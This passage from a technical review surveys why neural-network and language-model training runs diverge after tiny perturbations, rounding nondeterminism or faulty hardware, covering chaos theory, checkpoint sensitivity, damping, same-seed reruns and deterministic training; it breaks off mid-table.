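with starting weights of typical size 1 and a single training example. If the current error is $r = f - y$, nearly half of all directions have curvature $-|r|/\sqrt n$, while the sharpness stays near 2 at any width. With an error of 1, the negative curvature is $-0.1$ for 100 units and $-0.01$ for 10,000.

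Training also reduces the error, which removes the remaining negative curvature. At a small learning rate, the difference between two copies of the network grows over the whole run by a factor of at most about $e^{|r_0|/(2\sqrt n)}$, where $r_0$ is the starting error and $n$ is the number of units. For a starting error of 1, the limit is about 5% growth with 100 units and 0.5% with 10,000.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that their shallow, wide network was the most stable because it is closer to this linear regime. But ResNet-8 differs from ResNet-20 in both depth and width, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The remaining barriers also show that the network was still far from the linear limit early in training. This is consistent with Fort and colleagues' finding that a linear approximation described their networks well only after the early sensitive period.

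The argument that wide networks train linearly depends on scaling the starting weights and learning rates in a particular way as the network grows. With other scalings, even a very wide network can keep changing its internal features, and the second part of the Hessian still matters.

### Depth and the edge of chaos over layers

Depth can make a network sensitive to its input before training begins. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, review the theory for wide networks with random weights, which Poole and colleagues and Schoenholz and colleagues developed in 2016 and 2017. If two inputs differ slightly, each layer multiplies the squared distance between their signals by

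$$\chi = C_W \big\langle \sigma'(z)^2 \big\rangle$$

Here $C_W$ sets the variance of the starting weights, $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation function, and the brackets mean the average over the signals $z$ in the layer. The Lyapunov exponent over layers is $\tfrac12 \ln\chi$. Differences grow exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase ($\chi > 1$) and shrink in the ordered phase ($\chi < 1$). The edge of chaos over layers is at $\chi = 1$.

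Gradients travelling backwards through the network follow the same rule. With $\chi = 1.21$, both signal differences and gradients grow by a factor of 1.1 per layer, or a factor of 117 over 50 layers. With $\chi = 0.81$, they shrink to 0.5% of their original size over the same 50 layers. For ReLU units, the slope is 1 for half the signals and 0 for the rest, so the boundary between growth and shrinkage is at $C_W = 2$. Kwok and colleagues start their networks with this variance.

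These factors also affect the curvature of the loss. Consider a chain of 50 layers with one weight each, whose output is the product of all the weights. If every weight equals $c$, the sharpness at a minimum is $50\,c^{98}$. At $c = 1$ the sharpness is 50, which allows learning rates up to 0.04. At $c = 1.1$ it is about 570,000, and the learning rate limit falls to 0.0000035. At $c = 0.9$ the limit is much higher, but the gradients are so small that training starts very slowly.

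A chain that amplifies its input does not necessarily make nearby training runs diverge faster. When the output is too high by 1, the chain has directions with curvature $-c^{48}$, which is $-1$ at $c = 1$ and about $-97$ at $c = 1.1$. At the largest learning rates allowed at the minima, a difference in those directions grows by 4% per step at $c = 1$ but only 0.03% at $c = 1.1$. The chain with $c = 1.1$ is chaotic over layers, but its training runs separate more slowly because it needs a much smaller learning rate.

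Real networks complicate this calculation. ResNets and transformers add each block's output to its input, which makes signals less likely to vanish with depth, and normalization layers keep rescaling those signals. Also, the starting weights determine $\chi$ only before training, but how far two runs separate depends on the Hessians along their whole path.

Lesser and Chowdhury tested the theory by randomly assigning one of two activation functions to each neuron. The theory predicts a critical mixture at which signal size stays constant from layer to layer. Networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST performed best on test data near that mixture. This result supports the link between signal propagation and learning, but the experiments did not measure whether nearby training runs diverge.

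There is also little direct evidence on how depth affects training sensitivity. Jiménez-González and colleagues tested a network with a second hidden layer, but they also halved the width of each layer and nearly halved the number of weights, so the test did not isolate depth.

### Exponents over layers in trained language models

Training can considerably change how sensitive a network's layers are to small changes in their input. Farid measured this sensitivity in checkpoints of two small language models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12. He estimated the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a small change in its input, then took the logarithm and subtracted the growth of the signal itself. He averaged the results over eight prompts of 16 tokens each.

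| Model | Mean exponent of single layers, before and after training | Exponent of the whole stack per layer, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.87 → about 1.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 → 2.17 | 0.45 → 0.58 |

Individual layers became much more sensitive, but the sensitivity of the whole network changed far less. According to Farid, this is because a direction that one layer stretches strongly becomes less likely to line up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. In Pythia-70M, the exponent of the whole stack settled within the first 3% of training, while the exponents of individual layers were still rising at the last checkpoint.

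These positive exponents over layers do not imply a positive exponent over training steps. Farid measured the near-zero exponents over steps in a different model, the one-block transformer, so his results do not show how the two kinds of exponent are related within one network.

### Evidence for each setting

| Setting | Theoretical prediction | Measured effect on separation | Strength of evidence |
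|---|---|---|---|
| Longer warm-up | Less overshooting early on, though some may only be delayed | Lower barriers | Moderate: two studies agree on the direction |
| Larger batches | Less noise and less variation between steps, but possibly higher curvature | Copies with different batches stay together more often; reports conflict for copies with the same batches | Moderate for different batches, weak for the same batches |
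| Adam instead of SGD | Can amplify differences in weights with small gradients | Higher barriers and larger weight distances | Limited: one learning rate per optimizer |
| Weight decay | Small direct shrinkage; possible rise in curvature through normalization | Conflicting reports | Weak |
| More momentum | Faster growth at the same learning rate; little change if a small learning rate is adjusted to match | More loss spikes; larger distances in experiments that also varied architecture | Weak |
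| Greater width | No exponential separation in the linear limit | Lower barriers in a network that was also shallower | Strong theory for the limit, weak measurements |
| Greater depth | Higher curvature and a lower usable learning rate if signals grow over layers | No comparison that isolates depth | Weak |

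## Small perturbations in language-model training

Researchers can copy and perturb a language model partway through training, as they do with image classifiers. Liu and colleagues did this with two models. They trained a small one with 76.8 million weights from scratch for 5,000 steps on about 655 million tokens of web text. They also trained the second version of OLMo-1B, a pretrained open model with about 1.5 billion weights, for another 2,000 steps.

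At each checkpoint, the researchers perturbed either the weights or one of AdamW's two running averages in a random direction. The perturbation's length was $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$ times that of the vector being changed. They then trained the original and the perturbed copy on identical batches for 200 steps. Runs from selected checkpoints lasted up to 2,000 steps for the small model and 1,000 for OLMo-1B.

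### A sensitive checkpoint and a stable one

In the small model, the effect of a perturbation depended heavily on when it happened. A $10^{-5}$ change to the weights at step 2,000 altered 35.7% of the model's top next-token predictions within 200 steps. It also altered 16.2% of its answers to multiple-choice benchmarks. When both copies generated text by always picking the most likely next token, they produced the same 64-token continuation for only one of 128 prompts. A change of the same size at step 4,000 had little effect.

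| Comparison of the two copies | Perturbed at step 2,000 | Perturbed at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative difference between their updates after 200 steps | 0.960 | 0.039 |
| Relative distance between their weights after 1,000 steps | 0.39 to 0.40 | Below 0.015 |
| Top predictions that differ after 1,000 steps | About 27% | 1% to 1.5% |
| Benchmark answers that agree after 1,000 steps | 87% | 99% |
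| Generated texts that match exactly after 1,000 steps | 0% | 75% |

Liu and colleagues describe the updates at the sensitive checkpoint as nearly independent, which overstates the separation. Their relative difference of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 57° if the updates have the same length. Unrelated updates of equal length would be at 90° and differ by 1.41. Copies that trained on different batches reached about 1.43.

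The two copies' average losses on held-out text never differed by more than 0.06 nats per token. For comparison, the small model's loss fell from 5.48 to 3.92 over the sampled checkpoints.

### How the loss can hide a different model

A model's top prediction changes when another token overtakes it, and this takes very little if the two were almost tied. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 20.1% and another 19.9%. Swapping these probabilities changes the top prediction, but it changes the loss at that position by only 0.01 nats if one of the two tokens is correct, and by nothing otherwise. More generally, let $\mu$ be the gap between the two highest logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The top prediction is certain to survive only if

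$$\max_i |\Delta z_i| < \frac{\mu}{2}$$

where $\Delta z_i$ is the change in the logit of token $i$.

Average accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel. In one test, Liu and colleagues compared the copies on 200 questions from PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks. The copies disagreed on 28 questions, yet both scored 56.0%. Each question has two options, so the perturbed copy must have gained 14 correct answers and lost 14.

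When two copies of a model generate text and one token differs, they continue from different text, so later tokens are likely to differ too. A single changed token can therefore change most of an answer while barely affecting a loss averaged over thousands of positions.

The small model's low accuracy probably makes the effect larger. Guessing would score 50% on PIQA, so a model that scores 56% must assign the two answers similar probabilities on many questions. The 35.7% figure therefore depends on both how far the copies separated and how many predictions were already near-ties.

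### Optimizer memory

Perturbing AdamW's memory separated the copies about as much as perturbing the weights. With perturbations of size $10^{-5}$, the average difference between updates after 200 steps was 0.505 when the weights were perturbed, 0.507 for the average gradient and 0.529 for the average squared gradient. A checkpoint that stored the weights exactly but the optimizer's memory only approximately could therefore lead to a different run.

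For the weights and the average gradient, the final separation hardly depended on the size of the perturbation, so it had probably saturated and is not a measure of how fast the copies separated. These similar numbers therefore do not show that training amplifies all three differences at the same rate.

Rounding may be another reason why the perturbation's size mattered so little. The small model's calculations mostly used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. A $10^{-5}$ change leaves most rounded weights as they were, but roughly one in several hundred crosses a rounding boundary and changes by about half a percent. Together these changes are about $2 \times 10^{-4}$ of the weight vector's length, 20 times the intended perturbation. Making the perturbation ten times smaller would shrink the rounded difference only about threefold. But rounding cannot explain the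 contrast between steps 2,000 and 4,000, because the arithmetic was the same at both.

Perturbing the average squared gradient had a different effect. As the perturbation grew from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, the distance between the copies' weights rose from 0.113 to 0.818. One likely cause is that the perturbation, though tiny relative to the whole list, adds noise of similar size to every entry, while the entries themselves differ enormously. For weights with small gradients, the noise can exceed the entry, and Liu and colleagues set any entry that would become negative to zero. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the next step then divides by only about 3% of the current gradient, so such a weight can move about 30 times as far as usual.

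### Learning rate predicts separation better than the proposed score

Liu and colleagues propose a score for finding sensitive checkpoints in advance. To compute it, they follow a tiny random difference in the weights through AdamW's difference equations for three steps (one for OLMo-1B), using one batch, and measure how strongly the last step stretches that difference. The score is not a Lyapunov exponent, because it does not add up the growth over the steps, and they treat it only as a way to rank checkpoints.

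Their appendix shows that simpler quantities predict the separation better than the score does. Across ten checkpoints of the small model, the final difference between updates had a correlation of 0.984 with the learning rate, 0.979 with the size of the update, and 0.640 with the score.

The replications fit the same explanation. Liu and colleagues trained the small model with three seeds and tested the highest- and lowest-scoring checkpoints they had selected in each run. The learning rate rose to 0.0008 over the first 1,000 steps and then followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of that. Calculating its value at each tested checkpoint gives this ordering:

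| Seed | Step | Learning rate | Median difference between updates after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.00077 | 0.957 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.00069 | 0.960 |
| 3 | 3,500 | 0.00030 | 0.236 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.00019 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.00008 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.00008 | 0.022 |

A moderate change in learning rate could produce this sharp contrast. When learning rates are small, the logarithm of the growth caused by negative curvature is proportional to the learning rate. The learning rate at step 2,000 was about 3.7 times as high as at step 4,000. If differences grew 100-fold in 200 steps at the lower rate, the same curvature would make them grow about 25 million-fold in 200 steps at the higher rate, more than enough to reach saturation.

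After warm-up, the learning rate falls as training continues, so either the lower learning rate or the longer training could explain why late checkpoints are more stable. But the ten checkpoints included step 500, halfway through warm-up, when the learning rate was half its peak. If sensitivity simply declined with training time, this checkpoint would have considerably weakened the correlation between sensitivity and learning rate.

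The score may still contain some extra information. After allowing for learning rate and update size, its correlation with the growth of the separation was 0.69, just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.057$). Liu and colleagues also predicted each seed's behaviour from the other two. Adding the score to simpler measurements reduced the error by 4% for the final difference between updates and by 6% for disagreement between predictions, but increased it by 4% for early growth and by 3% for the distance between weights. With only three seeds, their significance test cannot produce a $p$-value below 0.25, so it could not have confirmed a real improvement.

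They also paired checkpoints from different seeds at the same step, with nearly the same learning rate and loss. Across ten such pairs, the median difference in update separation between the higher- and lower-scoring checkpoints was only 0.003. This is strong evidence that the score isn't needed to detect the contrast between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

The learning rate is unlikely to be the only cause of sensitivity in every network. In the ResNet-20 experiments by Kwok and colleagues, early perturbations lost much of their effect while the learning rate was still rising.

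### OLMo-1B and Muon

The effect was much weaker in OLMo-1B. Small perturbations had changed 2.27% of its top predictions after 200 steps and 2.30% after 1,000 steps. About a third of the generated texts differed, while the loss differed by less than 0.001 nats. In several cases the weights of the two copies moved closer together between steps 200 and 1,000, which rules out sustained exponential separation in those cases.

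This comparison does not show that larger models are more stable, because the two models also differed in prior training and learning rate. OLMo-1B had already completed a long pretraining run, and its peak learning rate of 0.00002 was one-fortieth of the small model's.

Liu and colleagues also trained OLMo-1B with Muon, an optimizer that keeps an average of past gradients but not of their squares. They used Muon for the hidden weight matrices and AdamW for the remaining weights. Before each step, Muon adjusts the matrix of averaged gradients so that the update is about equally strong in all of the matrix's main directions. Perturbing Muon's memory had nearly the same effect as perturbing the weights. Across nine matched comparisons, the median ratio between the resulting update differences was 0.97. Sensitivity to optimizer memory therefore doesn't depend on Adam's division by past gradients.

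With Muon, the copies disagreed on 1.1% to 1.6% of top predictions after 200 steps. If each token of a 64-token text had a 1.3% chance of differing, independently of the others, about 43% of the texts would match exactly. On average, 59% matched for perturbations at step 250 and 40% for those at step 2,000, though each test used only 32 prompts. Over the same period, the final distance between the copies' weights fell sixfold, so small gaps between weights can evidently still affect generated text. The distance probably fell because the learning rate shrank, since the copies' updates differed by a similar proportion throughout.

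Within three steps, the distance between the copies in these runs rose from $10^{-6}$ to between 0.02 and 0.07. Much of this rise may be a single jump, when rounding first makes the two gradients differ, rather than the repeated exponential growth seen in chaos. Exponential growth would require an extremely fast rate of about 3.4 to 3.7 per step, and it must have stopped almost at once, because the copies' updates were only about 0.06 to 0.09 apart after 200 steps. The two distances may also not be comparable, since the starting one reflects only the weights and the later one probably includes the difference between updates.

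Training on a different stream of data from step 1,000 changed 8.7% of top predictions, compared with at most 1.9% for a small perturbation to the weights or memory.

### Damping as a remedy

Since some checkpoints amplify differences more than others, Liu and colleagues tried damping training only around the sensitive ones. They first trained the small model normally and recorded its scores. In a second run, they damped the steps that followed high-scoring checkpoints, in five ways:

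- lowering the learning rate
- shrinking the average gradient
- updating the average squared gradient more slowly
- enlarging the number that Adam divides by
- limiting the size of each update relative to the weights.

At step 2,000, damping reduced the disagreement between top predictions from 35.7% to 0.83%. The share of benchmark answers that changed fell from 16.2% to 0.07%, and the share of generated texts that were identical rose from 0.8% to 88.3%.

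Damping made the model worse, raising validation loss from 3.919 to 4.030. This is about a 12% increase in perplexity, a measure of how many tokens the model is effectively choosing between. Stronger damping kept the copies even closer together but raised the loss to 4.143. Each damped step also took 21% longer to compute.

| Training method | Average difference between updates after 200 steps | Validation loss |
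|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.514 | 3.919 |
| Weak damping, timed by the score | 0.453 | 3.934 |
| Medium damping, timed by the score | 0.227 | 4.030 |
| Medium damping, timed by gradient size | 0.244 | 4.028 |
| Medium damping, timed by update size | 0.245 | 4.088 |
| Strong damping, timed by the score | 0.137 | 4.143 |

Using the score to time the damping added little to the effect of damping itself. Timing it by the size of the gradient instead, which requires no special calculation, gave a 7% larger difference between updates at almost the same loss. This reduced disagreement between top predictions slightly further, to 0.76%, but fewer generated texts matched.

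The test also covers only a short period. Damping was active from step 1,500 to step 3,000, so the copies split at step 2,000 were damped for all 200 steps and might still diverge after damping ends. An ordinary run with a 20% lower learning rate still had a difference of 0.783 at its sensitive checkpoint. Liu and colleagues did not test whether a lower learning rate throughout training could match the effect of damping for the same increase in loss.

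### Fine-tuning after longer pretraining

Most users of language models fine-tune an existing model, training it further on a smaller, specialized dataset, rather than pretrain their own. Kwok and colleagues tested whether longer pretraining makes fine-tuning more stable. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, early and late, perturbed one copy during fine-tuning, and measured the loss barrier between the two resulting models.

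For image classifiers, longer pretraining lowered the barrier. The networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from late pretraining checkpoints, perturbations of up to 1% of the starting scale left practically no barrier.

Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. Kwok and colleagues tested MultiBERT, a set of models that classify text, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. The fully pretrained model had the largest barriers on two of five tasks: deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The first version of OLMo-1B, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, also had higher barriers after longer pretraining, across checkpoints from 4 billion to 3 trillion tokens. Each result averages only two runs.

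The reversal may come from a general increase in sensitivity during pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that when a model has been pretrained on more tokens, random noise of a fixed size worsens its predictions more, and fine-tuning with fixed settings does more damage to what it had already learned.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute this fragility to the falling learning rate, which allows training to enter regions of higher sharpness. In the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once it began to fall. Fine-tuning also caused more forgetting when it started from those later checkpoints. They note that their evidence does not prove causation.

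This could reconcile the fine-tuning results with the stability of late checkpoints in the small model. While pretraining continues at a low learning rate, the steps are short enough to keep nearby copies together even where the loss is sharp. Fine-tuning starts a new schedule from the same sharp region, and its larger steps may separate the copies. Nobody has tested this directly. Studies of forgetting measure how much one model loses during fine-tuning, which doesn't show how far apart two perturbed copies would end up.

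For MultiBERT, Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between weight distance and loss barriers. Barriers did correlate with differences between the models' internal representations.

### Disturbances from faulty hardware

Defective chips provide a less controlled version of the same experiment, on larger models. Some occasionally return wrong results without reporting an error, a problem called silent data corruption. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 faulty machines from a cloud provider and trained the same model on each of them and on a healthy one. They made all calculations deterministic, so only the faults could make the training runs differ.

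Ma and colleagues trained a 32-layer language model from scratch. At any single step, hardware faults changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its length, and usually by much less. The loss stayed almost identical to that on healthy hardware, but the weights drifted away from those of the healthy run. On one machine, the weights matched exactly until a fault occurred after step 450, then separated quickly. The weights drifted at about the same speed on most machines, although some machines made errors far more often than others. They conclude that the faults trigger the separation and the loss surface largely determines its speed. Because faults kept occurring, the experiment cannot isolate how one initial difference grows.

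Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions. The table compares the share of answers that changed because of faults with the share that changed when a healthy machine used a different data order. It leaves out one run that a late loss spike ruined and the machines whose faults changed no answers.

| Task | Accuracy on healthy hardware | Answers changed by faults | Answers changed by a new data order |
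|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 90.8% | 4.5% to 6.2% | 6.7% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 83.8% | 14% to 17% | 18.7% |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 37.2% | 35% to 42% | 56.8% |

Far more answers changed on the task that was hardest for the model, as one would expect if answers that were nearly tied flip most easily. Accuracy mostly stayed close to that of the healthy run.

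*LLM-PRISM* (2026) also reports that numerically small faults can change a model's weights and behaviour while the loss looks normal. Altenbernd (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights and found lasting differences between their weights. Repeating the latest step whenever a detector flagged a suspicious update largely prevented the harm. Unlike damping, this removes the disturbance without making training less sensitive, so it cannot help with disturbances the detector misses.

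### Recovery is a different question

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, perturbed training in a wider range of settings. They tested both GPT-2 language models with 124 to 774 million weights and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Their disturbances were much larger. For example, they multiplied the learning rate by ten for ten steps or reversed the sign of 10% of the gradients.

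On a simulated running task, training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, never recovered from a single spike in the learning rate, though two other methods did. In the published summary, runs recovered without delay from a learning-rate spike or from noise in the weights, but took 113 steps to recover from reversed gradients.

Zhang and colleagues call training stable if performance returns to its earlier level. By that definition, the small language model was stable at step 2,000, even though the perturbation changed more than a third of its top predictions. Zhang and colleagues found that late disturbances more often caused permanent collapse, whereas Kwok and colleagues found that early ones had the most influence on which model a run produced.

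### What remains untested at frontier scale

None of these experiments perturbed a frontier model once and followed it to the end of pretraining. The largest pretraining test with a single small perturbation and identical later batches used a model with 1.5 billion weights, and the copies trained for at most 1,000 further steps. The small model trained on less than a thousandth of the 3 trillion tokens used for the first OLMo-1B. Liu and colleagues did not measure loss barriers, so their separated copies may or may not share a basin.

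Frontier models may have fewer near-ties on easy questions, which would reduce the number of changed answers, but they also write much longer texts. If each token independently had a 0.01% chance of differing, two copies would write different 10,000-token answers 63% of the time. Many of those differences could be harmless changes of wording, so exact matching would be a poor measure of whether the models reason or behave differently.

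In reinforcement learning after pretraining, the model generates part of its own training data. One changed token can therefore alter the next batch, after which two copies of the model no longer train on the same data. Replaying identical batches to both copies would remove this feedback, so an experiment would have to measure how far the copies diverge both with and without it.

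## Repeating a run with the same seed

Two training runs with the same code, data and seed usually end with different weights. The differences start as rounding errors. Unlike a single controlled perturbation, rounding adds new differences at every step.

### Why identical runs differ

Computers round the result of almost every operation, so a sum can depend on the order of its additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 32-bit arithmetic, where $(10^8 + 10^{-6}) - 10^8$ comes out as 0 but $(10^8 - 10^8) + 10^{-6}$ comes out as $10^{-6}$.

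GPUs, the chips that do most training, add long lists of numbers in parallel. When a GPU computes a language model's gradients, many of its processors each work out part of a sum. In the fastest method, each processor adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on small differences in timing, which the seed does not control.

Each error is tiny. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one operation from cuDNN, a widely used library for training on GPUs. Choosing a seed does not make cuDNN's results repeatable, but users can switch its nondeterminism off.

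### Changing one bit of one weight

Summers and Dinneen measured how much each source of randomness contributes to the differences between trained networks. The sources were the starting weights, the order of the images, the random alterations to the images, and cuDNN. For each source, they trained a 14-layer ResNet 100 times on CIFAR-10, varying that source and holding the others fixed. Whichever source varied, two networks disagreed on between 10.5% and 10.7% of test images. Rounding differences from cuDNN alone caused about as much disagreement as new starting weights.

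They then fixed every source and changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. This usually had the same effect as varying everything:

| Network and task | Disagreement when all random choices vary | Disagreement after a one-bit change |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.7% | 20.6% |
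| Small recurrent language model, news text | 17.4% | 17.7% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.56% | 0.30% |

In one pair of CIFAR-10 runs, the gap in accuracy was 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the gap was about 0.1 points, but networks from such pairs still disagree on a tenth of the images.

Summers and Dinneen also divide the final change in accuracy by the size of the initial change, which gives a ratio of $2.6 \times 10^8$. This ratio is a poor measure of how fast the runs separated, because the final disagreement was about the same for a one-bit change as for new starting weights. A larger initial change would therefore have given a smaller ratio.

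Linear classifiers, however, stayed almost exactly on their original path after a one-bit change and made the same predictions on every test image. The loss of a linear classifier has no negative curvature, so at a suitable learning rate, training does not amplify the difference. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make the final accuracy vary from run to run.

In another test, Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for a while, then let one source of randomness vary. Starting the variation after 50 of the 500 epochs barely reduced the spread in final accuracy. This could still be consistent with the early sensitive period that Frankle and colleagues and Kwok and colleagues found, because the learning rate was still close to its peak when the variation began, and the variation continued for the remaining 450 epochs. Networks in the same basin can also differ in accuracy, so a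 wide spread doesn't imply a loss barrier.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) repeated the one-weight experiment with short training runs. With all seeds fixed, training produced the same network every time. Slightly changing one initial weight altered 7.0% to 7.5% of predictions, and making the change later in training altered fewer.

Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces the disagreement without making training less sensitive. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the average predictions of two groups of 20 networks disagreed on 2.0% of images.

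### Pretraining the same language model again

These experiments used small networks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, repeated the full pretraining of a language model with about a billion weights. The original model was trained on 100 billion tokens over 69,369 steps and came from DataDecide, a public collection of models that includes several seeds for each dataset.

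Chang and colleagues trained it twice more from the same seed. Both reruns began with exactly the same weights as the original run. The order of the data also matched, as far as they could check. One check used the fact that a model has a lower loss on batches it has just seen. For smaller DataDecide models, the loss was about 0.30 nats lower on the batches that came just before a checkpoint in the reconstructed order than on the batches that came there in other orders.

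The original run used different hardware and software versions from the two reruns, so its distance from them could have causes other than nondeterminism. The reruns used the same GPU model and software, so the distance between them is a better measure of nondeterminism.

#### The first hundred steps

To find out when same-seed runs separate, Chang and colleagues also trained three copies for 100 steps, two on the same machine and the third on another machine with the same type of GPU. After the first step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed between copies. The relative distance between copies (the distance divided by the length of the weight vector) was then $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$. The loss, logged to four digits, first differed somewhere between steps 7 and 26. By step 100, the relative distance was 0.019 between the copies on the same machine and 0.020 between copies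 on different machines.

Earlier studies of image classifiers also found that repeated runs diverge. Chang and colleagues cite Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), who found that the weights of two runs diverged within 100 steps even with every other factor fixed. Chang and colleagues also list Zhuang and colleagues (2022) among studies in which runs with every seed fixed ended up different.

#### How far apart the runs end

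If two weight vectors have the same length and the angle between them is $\phi$, their relative distance is

$$\frac{\|a - b\|}{\|a\|} = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\phi}$$

Unrelated vectors in a space with millions of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so $\cos\phi$ is close to zero and the distance is close to $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. In models with 150 million weights, Chang and colleagues measured this distance between runs with different seeds at step 1,250, 3% of the way through training. Two same-seed runs were already 1.12 apart at that step, an angle of about 68°.

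The billion-weight runs diverged in a similar way. At step 2,500, the two reruns were 85% as far apart as runs with different seeds. At the end, they were 1.32 apart, compared with 1.42 for different seeds. The first rerun ended 1.34 from the original, so changing the hardware and software added little to the distance.

The cosine similarity between the final weights of the original run and the first rerun was 0.110, an angle of about 84°. For two runs with different seeds, it was 0.0004. The same-seed runs therefore ended with slightly similar weights, perhaps because they started from the same point.

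The reruns still performed about as well as the originals. Their final losses on held-out text were 2.649 and 2.652, while the three original runs averaged 2.655. Their average benchmark scores were 58.1% and 57.8%, compared with 57.9% for the originals. After further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, runs with the same seed agreed on which requests to refuse only slightly more often than runs with different seeds.

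Nondeterminism also makes it hard to check whether someone has reproduced a training run correctly. Chang and colleagues expected the perplexity of a 150-million-weight copy to stay within 1% of the original's on each of eleven collections of text, but the largest difference was 4.7%. They then trained a second copy for 7,500 steps, and the two copies differed from each other by at least as much. A mismatch of that size is therefore not evidence of an error in the code.

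Rounding occasionally changes a run's outcome noticeably. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), which studies small language models whose weights take only two values, reports that repeated runs usually differ by up to 0.02 nats in loss, but that GPU nondeterminism can also affect whether a run stalls.

#### Post-training separates the runs less

Repeating only post-training had a much smaller effect. Chang and colleagues post-trained the same pretrained model twice with the same seed, and nondeterminism left the two copies' weights 6.4 units apart. With different seeds, which here change only the order of the examples, the weights ended 34.3 units apart. The same-seed distance was thus 19% of the different-seed distance in post-training, compared with about 94% in pretraining.

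These percentages differ greatly, but they are not fully comparable because a new pretraining seed also changes the starting weights. Post-training is shorter and uses low learning rates, which may give small differences less chance to grow.

### Accumulation or amplification?

Reruns show that rounding is enough to produce a different model, but they don't give a Lyapunov exponent. Between steps 1 and 100, the distance between the billion-weight copies grew about 7,600-fold. If all of that growth came from amplifying the difference at step 1, the exponent would be 0.09 per step. But every step also added new rounding errors, and we can't tell from a rerun how much of the growth came from them and how much from amplifying earlier errors.

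If training did not amplify errors and each step added an error as large as the first, the total after 100 steps would be at most 0.00025, far below the measured distance of 0.019. But the learning rate usually rises early in training, and larger steps produce larger errors. If the errors grew in proportion to the step number and all pointed in the same direction, they would add up to 0.013, about two-thirds of the measured distance. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the total would be only 0.0015.

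Amplification therefore looks likely, but the size of the later errors is uncertain. With an optimizer like Adam, the first step depends almost only on the signs of the gradients, so much of their rounding error doesn't affect it. Rounding error affects later steps more, so the difference after step 1 may be a poor estimate of how much noise each later step adds.

The later measurements don't establish the growth rate either. At 0.09 per step, the distance would reach 1 by about step 145, but the next published distance for these models is at step 2,500, when the separation had already slowed. The final distance is even less informative about the growth rate, since fast and slow growth can both end near the limit of 1.41. All the billion-weight reruns also use one seed and one dataset.

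Separating the two needs arithmetic that repeats exactly, as in the single-perturbation experiments by Kwok and colleagues.

### Training that repeats exactly

Engineers can remove nondeterminism by forcing the hardware to add numbers in a fixed order. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, explains that this requires turning off several optimizations, including the automatic choice of the fastest routine. The number of GPUs, the division of work between them and the software versions generally have to stay the same between runs. AMD recommends the setting for debugging, not for production runs.

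Some companies nevertheless train this way. Qiang and colleagues, several of whom work at ByteDance, describe deterministic training as an increasingly common industry standard. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese lab DeepSeek wrote deterministic routines for pretraining and post-training, "with minimal performance overhead".

That result depends on specially written software. When AMD tested a small version of the same design on its own system, two kinds of routine still gave different results with both main determinism settings on. AMD found a configuration that repeated exactly, but it needed so much memory that it worked only for short texts.

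Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, went further and made training give identical bits on different kinds of hardware. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay one of its training steps on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same result. This required every device to:

- add numbers in the same order
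- round combined multiplications and additions in the same way
- treat extremely small numbers as zero
- calculate each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence.

Donaghy and colleagues want outsiders to be able to check that a published model came from the stated data and code. An ordinary rerun can't establish this, because even an honest one ends up with very different weights. Replaying the whole run on one machine would take too long, so they propose that many people each check individual steps.

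The cost depends on how much has to repeat:

| What repeats exactly | Source | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
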